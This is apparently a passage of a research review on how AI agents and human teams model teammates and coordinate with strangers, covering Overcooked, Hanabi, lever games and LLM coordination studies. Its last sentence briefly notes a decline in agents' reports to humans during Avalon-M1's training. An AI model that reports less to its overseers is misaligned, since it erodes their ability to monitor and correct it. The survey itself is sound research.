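In the first game against OG, the predictions rose for all five heroes before some attacks, and all five took part. Before other attacks, the predictions stayed low for one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. The predictions also changed when plans changed. They rose for two heroes who attacked a tower, then fell back to zero when human players chased those heroes away. Computer-controlled creatures destroyed the tower half a minute later.

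Raiman and colleagues found evidence of such plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. When they compared the network's memory at different points in training, later versions allowed earlier predictions. This suggests that training added useful information to the memory, although they did not compare the memory with the raw observation.

These predictions are about each hero's own part in the attack. A hero's memory could encode that the hero is heading for the middle tower but not who else is going. Five heroes also don't need models of their teammates to choose the same tower, because they run the same network on nearly the same observations and can each arrive at the same plan separately.

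The predictor of a hero's final wealth rank comes a little closer to a teammate model, because a rank depends on what the teammates earn. Raiman and colleagues also used the heroes' memories to predict when the enemy would destroy a building, which involves the behavior of other agents. Those predictions kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000, whereas predictions of the team's own attacks were at their best by about version 10,000. To look for a teammate model, researchers could try to predict from one hero's memory what a particular teammate will do, and check whether they could predict it just as well from the observation alone.

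### Learning how good a partner is

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used versions of all three tests in Overcooked. They trained an agent with memory to deliver soups with many partners and gave it no extra reward for predicting them. The partners could prepare ingredients or serve, and they differed in how long they had to pause between actions on each job. The agent could not observe the length of these pauses directly. Unlike an ordinary cook, it could choose at every step which job its partner did.

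A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, could predict a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probe did no better than one trained on random data, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, and did so more consistently than an agent without memory or one that had trained with a single partner.

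In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the opposite. The agent gave the new partner mostly serving work, and the rate of soup deliveries recovered. The agent had practiced this, since about half of its training games included a change of partner.

The strongest evidence for the reaction hypothesis comes from agents that could not choose their partner's job. They trained with the same variety of partners, but the probes found much less information about speed in their memories, even less than in the memory of an agent that had only ever had one partner. Agents don't seem to learn to keep information they can't use. Ordinary teammates can't give each other orders either, though a cook can still influence its partner by taking a job or leaving it.

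The probes may overstate how much the agents had worked out. Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged each agent's memory over the game so far, and that average could reveal a slow partner even if the memory at each moment recorded only whether the partner had just moved. But they averaged every agent's memory in the same way, so the averaging doesn't easily explain the differences between agents.

In the third experiment, "blind" agents could observe their own position and direction, their current square and anything they were holding, but not their partner. The partners prepared onions with varying amounts of random error. Blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents, too, had developed partner models.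 The number of soups can't establish this, because a blind agent also needs memory to keep track of pots it can't see. It may have learned a routine that works with almost anyone by practicing with varied partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared an agent's choices in the same situation with different partners. They trained the agent with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game's kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. A linear probe of the agent's memory identified its partner's training stage more accurately as the game went on.

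In one situation, the agent was holding an onion and could put it in either of two pots. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, which was more efficient. With an unskilled partner, it tended to use the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup. The situation was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the agent's memory of earlier play. This is good evidence that the agent used information about its partner, though it is one example that the researchers selected.

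The same kind of probe found no such information in an agent that had trained only with itself. That agent had neither varied partners nor training in prediction, and the lack of either could explain the difference. The experiment also can't show that agents develop models of their teammates just by learning roles, because the researchers trained the other agent to predict. They add that this agent's memory captured a partner's general skill rather than its specific intentions.

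Modeling a teammate may help an agent more when the agent can observe less. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), agents in a foraging game received a description of a teammate's goals, with random noise added to make it less reliable. Agents gained more from modeling the teammate's goals when the description was noisier.

### Inferring a partner's job from its movements

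Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, designed a teammate model instead of waiting for one to develop. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, is for agents that have never trained together and can't communicate. Each agent knows the recipe as a list of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate, and estimates who is working on what. With two agents and two subtasks there are four possible allocations, including two in which both agents work on the same subtask. Each agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

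P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at step t | state at step t, allocation),

where Π multiplies over all the steps so far. The starting probabilities, P(allocation), depend only on the state of the kitchen. Subtasks that can't begin yet get zero, and those that the agents can finish quickly get more. The other terms are higher for actions that bring an agent closer to finishing its subtask.

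Suppose a partner steps towards the tomato with probability 0.6 if it is going to chop the tomato, and 0.2 if it is going to chop the lettuce. An agent that starts out considering both equally likely is 75% sure of the tomato after one such step, 90% after two and 96% after three. The agent then does its own part of the most likely division of subtasks and plans its route around the partner's expected movements. If both agents have the same subtask, it works out a joint plan and follows its own half.

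The researchers compared this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Every agent in a team used the same method, and games ended after 100 steps if the team had not finished the dish.

| Method | Average steps, two agents | Average steps, three agents | Subtasks completed, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Same starting probabilities, but never updates them | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
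| Updates, but starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
| Updates, but never lets agents share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Picks its own quickest subtask and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

Observing the partner accounts for only part of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Two agents that never updated their probabilities took only about 6% longer than two that did, because they could usually tell from the state of the kitchen who should do what. With three agents, the difference grew to about 20%. Good starting probabilities and the ability to share a subtask, which some kitchens required, both mattered more than updating.

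Updating helped most when there were several equally good ways to proceed. In one kitchen, a divider meant that neither agent could make a salad alone, and they could combine the tomato, lettuce and plate in three different orders. Agents that did not update sometimes got stuck, each holding an object and needing the other to put its object down. Agents using Bayesian Delegation could resolve this by giving way.

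Forty-five people watched short scenes of two agents at work and rated how likely each agent was to be doing each subtask. Bayesian Delegation's estimates matched their ratings better than those of any of the four simpler methods. But Bayesian Delegation had at most a small advantage when paired with agents that used other methods.

None of the methods in the comparison had settled roles. A pair in which one agent had learned always to chop and the other always to serve might have done well without inferring anything about each other. The experiment therefore shows that prediction can help teammates when they first divide the work, but not that they need it afterwards. The researchers expect larger groups to rely more on hierarchies, norms and conventions, which are less flexible.

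### Adding up to a hidden number

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, studied how people take on roles when they know almost nothing about what their teammates are doing. A computer picks a number between 51 and 100, and each player submits a guess between 0 and 50. The guesses must add up to the computer's number. Players can't talk or see each other's guesses, but after each round they all get the same feedback on whether the total was too high or too low and, sometimes, by how much. In the experiment, 106 students played ten games each, in 18 groups of 2 to 17.

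A group whose members all react identically can get stuck. If ten players all change their guesses by the same whole number, the sum changes by a multiple of ten, so they can't correct an error of 7. Like the two agents in the two-job game, they have to behave differently from one another.

In groups of ten or more, each player became more consistent over a game in how strongly they reacted to feedback. Some kept adjusting their guesses while others hardly changed them, and groups whose players differed more in this way finished sooner. Groups of two or three did not finish sooner when their players differed more. Only four groups had ten or more players, so this is limited evidence for roles.

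In Roberts and Goldstone's simulations, players with simple reactions and no information about any individual teammate solved the game about as fast as people did. The simulated players kept changing their guesses by the same amount until the feedback switched between "too high" and "too low", and then often made smaller changes. When the feedback gave only the direction, their groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for people. The similar speed doesn't show that the simulated players took on the same roles as people.

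In informal interviews, many students from large groups said they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed a teammate would do it. Every large group had at least one student who expected the others to overreact and moved in the opposite direction to compensate. Roberts and Goldstone calculate that the groups would have finished sooner without this compensation.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had three groups of 200 teams play the direction-only version, each team made up of ten copies of GPT-4.1. In the first group, agents received plain instructions. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents received personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do.

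Agents differed more consistently from their teammates when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the instruction. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had the instruction. Riedl interprets this as a sign of stable coordination. Yet the three kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often they found the number. Another analysis suggested that the instruction helped indirectly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance. Because every agent with the instruction also had a persona, the experiment can't show what the instruction would do alone.

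The agents could not have built a model of any particular teammate, because they saw nobody else's guesses and did not know how many teammates they had. At most, they could reason about what other agents in general might do. Their roles are therefore not evidence that they modeled specific teammates. Randomness also helped. In earlier trials with plain instructions, raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half.

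Riedl's tests of other models suggest that reasoning about others can also hinder a team. Some agents using Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback. Teams using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

Researchers can also ask language models what they expect of their teammates. In *CollabSim* (2026), agents answered questions at each turn about the task and their teammates' intentions, and their confidence generally rose as the task went on. But their confidence could have risen without their answers becoming more accurate, and the questions may have prompted the agents to think about teammates they would otherwise have ignored.

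*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, a review of research on people, proposes that inferring what others are thinking helps group members take on complementary roles. According to the review, simpler mechanisms such as imitation can also produce some specialization, and insects have specialized roles too, but people are distinctive in how flexibly they take on new roles when a task requires it. This fits the results of Bayesian Delegation, where inference was most useful when the kitchen did not determine who should do what.

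### Knowing who knows what

People often can't tell what their teammates know from the state of a task. They can't tell from a half-built radio, for example, which member of the group remembers how to connect the next part. In what psychologists call transactive memory, group members remember different things and know who knows what. This knowledge of who knows what is a teammate model that covers what teammates know rather than what they will do next.

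In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three. People who had trained in a group kept the same teammates, while those who had trained individually joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

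To find out why, Liang and colleagues analyzed videotapes of the groups at work. They looked for signs of transactive memory, such as members remembering different parts of the procedure and trusting each other's knowledge, as well as other social influences. They concluded that training together had helped mainly by developing transactive memory. According to a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011), later laboratory and workplace studies consistently found that groups with stronger transactive memory performed better.

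In the radio experiment, the groups that trained together also knew each other better, so some of their advantage might have come from being more at ease with each other, though the videotape analysis points to transactive memory as the main cause. Members of a group could also remember different parts of the procedure without anyone knowing who remembered what. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, an experimenter could teach strangers different parts of the procedure and tell only some groups who had learned which part.

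Teams of language models can store knowledge about their members outside the models themselves. Pappu and colleagues' team of three models developed written instructions that accounted for DeepSeek-V3's strengths and weaknesses, so the team could benefit from that knowledge even if none of the models had learned it.

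## What happens when a familiar teammate is replaced

Suppose two cooks who trained together serve 14 soups in a game. An equally good cook from another training run then replaces one of them, and the new pair serves 3. The new partners may have learned incompatible ways of dividing the work. One of them may lack the skill to adapt to a partner that stands in odd places or works at a different speed. Or the cook who stayed may have less regard for an outsider's interests than for its old partner's. These explanations call for different remedies, and the usual tests can't detect a lack of regard for outsiders.

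### Mixing separately trained teams

In cross-play, researchers train several teams separately and then test members of different teams together. The teams are usually trained by the same method and differ only in their random starting values. Researchers measure how much an agent depends on its training partner by comparing its score with that partner to its score with partners from other runs.

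In the two-job game, every separately trained pair can score 1. But if the first agent learned to fetch onions in half the pairs and to serve in the other half, half of the mixed pairs will clash because both agents fetch or both serve. Cross-play then averages ½, although every agent does its own job perfectly. Self-play can't reveal the problem, because an agent's training partner always learned the other job.

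Larger teams are more fragile. Suppose five agents each keep to a different job, and a newcomer is equally likely to have learned any of the five. A newcomer that replaces one of them will then know the missing job only one time in five.

A replacement may fail to work well with its new partner even if both know the same job. In cross-play among nine agents, *NestRL* found that some pairs failed although both agents had settled on the same recipe.

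High cross-play scores can also be misleading. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that every run of one method might learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Agents from different runs would then do well together but still collide with anyone who walks counterclockwise.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

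Suppose two teammates are rewarded only if they choose the same lever out of ten. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1. If one of them is replaced by an agent from a separate training run, the new pair agree only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play doesn't teach them to, because agents trained together can get 1 from any of the others.

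The odd lever is safe only if the stranger reasons the same way. Suppose a fraction q of strangers choose it and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The odd lever then gives an average reward of 0.9q and each of the others gives (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is the better choice once q is above about 11%.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In every training game, each agent sees a differently relabeled version. The agents therefore learn to maximize

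E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, φ is a random relabeling, and E averages over the relabelings. Shuffling the nine equal levers makes it impossible to agree on one of them, but the odd lever stays where it is.

Other-Play can't solve the one-round version of the two-job game because neither job stands out as the odd lever did. Swapping the jobs' names leaves the game unchanged, so the relabeled partner fetches half the time whatever it has learned, and the team averages half a point. To do better, the agents need more rounds or a real difference between them, such as their positions. Over ten rounds, the earlier rule of keeping a job after a success and tossing a coin after a failure still earns about 9 points with a stranger who follows the same rule or always fetches.

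Even then, strangers can follow incompatible rules. Two agents who both swap jobs after every success also do different jobs from then on, so that rule earns about 9 points too. But if one agent keeps its job and the other swaps, every success is followed by a failure. They can expect about 3.4 points out of 10, fewer than if they had tossed a coin every round. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play does not reliably choose between incompatible policies that are equally good by its own standard. Their added tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they point out that researchers wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

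Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method. Some methods also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
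| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent hinted at a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colors so that agents can't give any single color a private meaning. Agents can still agree on a private meaning for color hints in general, and one agent trained with Other-Play used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". The method also requires someone to list the game's symmetries beforehand.

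Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored much higher, 20.99, in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values.

### Human-like partners and real people

Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked kitchens to test whether agents that work well together also work well with people. They collected about 16 games of people playing together in each kitchen, split the games into two halves and trained an imitation model on each half. They used one model as a practice partner for agents and the other to stand in for a human in the tests.

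Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of three, did very well with each other but much worse with the stand-in, which was an imitation model. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with it scored far higher. Agents that had practiced with the other imitation model came closer to that agent's score.

In a second test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents that had practiced with the imitation model did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues had first removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly tested the agent's limits or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

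Some failures occurred because the agents and people followed different conventions. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent waited for its human partner to serve from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually relied on everyone walking in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People often learned to work around such habits, which may be why the agents' training mattered less with human partners than with the stand-in.

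The imitation model has to be trained on human data, and it imitated people poorly in two of the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether it had helped only because its unpredictability exposed agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments made it look more plausible.

Carroll and colleagues caution that OpenAI Five's good results with human teammates may have come from the program's individual skill rather than from coordination.

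### Practice with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents with a varied population of other agents instead of a human model. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each before training, at half its final reward, and after training. A new agent then practiced with all 96 copies, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them.

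The partners had different conventions because they came from separate runs, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages of training. To find out how much the earlier stages mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained other agents with only the 32 fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with 32 finished partners |
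|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Separately trained agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practicing only with the 32 finished partners was not enough, even though they came from separate runs and could differ in their conventions. Agents apparently also need to practice with partners who are slow, stand still or make mistakes, though part of the improvement may have come from having three times as many partners. Giving the 32 finished partners different network designs raised the score with the human imitation from 4.7 to 7.0.

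In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. They delivered the most soups with the agents trained with all 96 versions, and preferred these agents as partners. Although trained without human data, these agents also did better than agents that had practiced with a model of human play. This supports the explanation Carroll and colleagues had doubted, that varied practice matters more than human-like practice. The agents used both pots about equally, as people do, so a person who used the "wrong" pot no longer caused a problem.

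Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises another objection, that an agent may learn one compromise policy for the whole population instead of adapting to each partner. In the two-job game, for example, an agent whose practice partners fetch 80% of the time can score 0.8 by ignoring its partner and always serving. It would score nothing with a partner who also serves.

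### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and pressing it lights the odd-numbered bulb for one animal and the even-numbered bulb for the other, so the second player can guess correctly whichever button the first one presses. Agents trained by self-play still failed with strangers because they had learned what to do only for the few bulbs their own partners lit. An agent that had practiced with random button presses succeeded with everyone.

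Gessler and colleagues suspected that something similar was happening in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens. They trained another ten from starting situations taken from games between agents from different training runs, such as a half-filled pot with a cook in an unusual place. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention.

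| Kitchen | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, cross-play | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, varied starts nearly closed the gap, so the agents had mostly lacked experience rather than compatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the same is largely true of Overcooked as a whole. Their conclusion is less secure for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. Agents can go around the ring in either direction, which is a real choice between conventions and may explain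 some of the remaining gap.

They then designed new kitchens in which experience alone should not be enough to work with a new partner. In one, only one cook can see which soup the customer wants. It can show its partner the recipe by pressing a button, which reduces the reward, or it can signal without a penalty, for example by putting an ingredient on a counter. Agents trained by self-play learned private signals, and scored 154 with their own partners but −55 with others. Training from varied starting states raised the score with other partners to −17, Other-Play raised it to 4, and practice with a population of partners raised it to 46.

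Another kitchen has no such button, so strangers must agree on signals during the game by noticing which deliveries succeed. In the simpler version, no method averaged more than 6 points in cross-play, while self-play agents averaged 145 with their own partners. The best cross-play result in any of the new kitchens was 112, in a kitchen where a cook could show its partner the recipe by starting to cook it. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, and a larger one might have done better.

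### One pair in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues kept the training partner the same and varied the kitchen. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and an agent practiced with itself in a large sample of them.

The first test of the idea was a simple game in which two agents earn points while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play agents can learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a stranger who learned the reverse. Agents trained with a population coped with strangers but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with random squares and starting positions scored 0.931 with strangers in a layout they had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. A fixed rule doesn't work when the squares keep moving, so these agents presumably had to learn to respond to the layout and to each other.

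Agents trained in a single Overcooked kitchen earned nothing in 100 new kitchens, even those that had practiced with a population. When agents trained in many kitchens got further practice in one, their cross-play improved there, but they became worse in new ones.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two kitchens. The many-kitchen agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they did better than population-trained agents that had. They did worse than agents trained with E3T, which makes the practice partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. But people rated the many-kitchen agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents lost points by getting out of people's way and going along with poor plans.

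Agents trained in varied kitchens can still develop private conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents that had practiced in many layouts handled new layouts well, but with new partners they scored only about half as much as agents that had also practiced with varied partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some agents trained across many kitchens preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

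Zhang and colleagues therefore trained agents in varied kitchens with varied partners, and had them practice predicting what would happen next. In a test with 73 people, these agents scored higher than those from five other methods, including Jha and colleagues' method but not E3T. Cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task. The agents can still fail when partners or kitchens are too different from those in training.

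### Fairer scores for newcomers

A low score with a stranger may mean only that the stranger is a weak player. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library of methods and test partners, therefore divides an agent's score with each partner by the best known score with that partner. An agent that helps a slow cook deliver 3 soups when 4 are possible gets 75%, and one that delivers 6 with a quick cook when 12 are possible gets 50%. In the library's own tests, training often underestimated the best possible score, which makes the percentages too high.

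*JaxAHT* compared methods for working with unfamiliar teammates, giving each the same computing budget, and found that none was consistently best. Learning a model of the teammate helped mainly in games where test partners kept to their roles, so identifying a new teammate's role is probably most useful when that role won't change. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used a language model to identify an Overcooked partner's type from a short record of its behavior. Showing the model examples of earlier games helped the agent adapt better.

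*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new partners and new kitchens separately, so researchers can tell which one causes a failure. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the methods that do best in cross-play also do best with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to find out.

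### Language models with strangers

Language models are trained on text about many human conventions, which might help them predict what a stranger will do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this with nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off as a signal, at no loss of points. The second player sees the light and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal, for a safe total of 5.

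If a stranger reads the signal correctly with probability p, signaling earns 20p − 10 points on average. This beats the safe 5 points only if p is above 75%. With no agreed meaning for the light, p is about one half, so signaling averages about zero points.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to mean cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, it turned the light on and GPT-5.2 guessed dog. Each model had described its own choice as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of tests, but in only about 5% after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so its partner couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

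More capable models did not reliably remove the wall more often. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Other games require the players to take different roles. In one, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to wait, but the game doesn't determine which. A similar game, set in a narrow tunnel, is based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to let the other pass. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs for both players, then combined one player's half of a program with the other player's half of a different program. Across the games, mixed halves did worse than matching ones, even when the same model had written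 both programs.

People often solve such problems with focal points, choices that stand out to everyone. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that language models can use focal points well in some games, but they warn against assuming that the same things stand out to models and people. A game can also have more than one focal point. In a version of the lever game by Hayler and colleagues, one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

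As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same written principle of avoiding signals or roles that they could just as well reverse. In the game with the light, the models then consistently removed the wall. Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principle helped much less when models wrote programs, and it made them too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. It works only if developers agree on it beforehand.

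### Surgeons and software teams

When a heart surgeon operates at more than one hospital, the team and equipment change but the surgeon stays the same, which makes it a natural test of what happens when teammates are replaced. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, while recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Some of a surgeon's skill therefore seems to depend on the hospital, though this comparison can't separate the effect of familiar colleagues from that of familiar equipment and routines.

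In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Huckman, Staats and Upton used records from an Indian software company to count how often team members had worked together before. Teams with more shared experience performed better, as did teams whose members had spent longer in their current roles. Years at the company were not consistently related to performance. Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) found that joint replacement surgery teams also finished operations faster when their members had more experience working together.

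These findings are observational, and managers may keep successful teams together. Familiar colleagues may also have several advantages at once, including transactive memory, compatible habits and more willingness to help each other.

### Regard for an outsider

A team with a shared reward may do worse after a teammate is replaced because the agents' conventions clash, because they lack skill at adapting, or both. Researchers can begin to separate these causes by giving agents more experience of unusual situations without letting them practice together, as Gessler and colleagues did. If the agents then do as well with new teammates as with familiar ones, they mainly lacked skill, but if a gap remains, their conventions may be incompatible. Running each agent alone, as researchers did with small language models, shows whether it can do the whole job but not whether it can work with a new teammate.

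None of these tests can show whether an agent has less regard for an outsider's interests. Suppose an agent tries to maximize its own reward plus λ times its partner's, where λ measures its regard for that partner. Under a shared reward both get the same amount R, so the agent maximizes

R + λR = (1 + λ)R.

The best policy is the same for every λ above −1. An agent that cares nothing about a stranger (λ = 0) has as much reason to help as one that cares about the stranger as much as itself (λ = 1), because helping raises its own reward too. So neither a drop in the score after a replacement nor a steady score is evidence of how much the agent cares about its new teammate.

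Human partners also care about things the score doesn't measure. Jha and colleagues' participants got higher scores with E3T agents but found other agents less frustrating. Ratings like these show how people experienced an agent, but not whether it would give up any reward for their sake. Strouse and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that an agent's behavior will match its partners' preferences or serve their welfare.

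To measure regard, researchers have to let the players' interests differ. Suppose an agent can take 6 points and leave its partner none, or take 5 and give its partner 5. If λ is the weight it gives its partner's points, it should share when 5 + 5λ > 6, or λ > 0.2. If it shares with its old partner but not with a newcomer, it may have less regard for the newcomer. The choice needs no coordination, so neither a clash of conventions nor a lack of skill at adapting can explain the difference. But the agent may expect its old partner to return the favor, so the test should use a single choice that the partner never learns about. The decline in reports to humans during Avalon-M1's training doesn't show whether agents have less regard for outsiders, because those tests did not compare outsiders with familiar partners.
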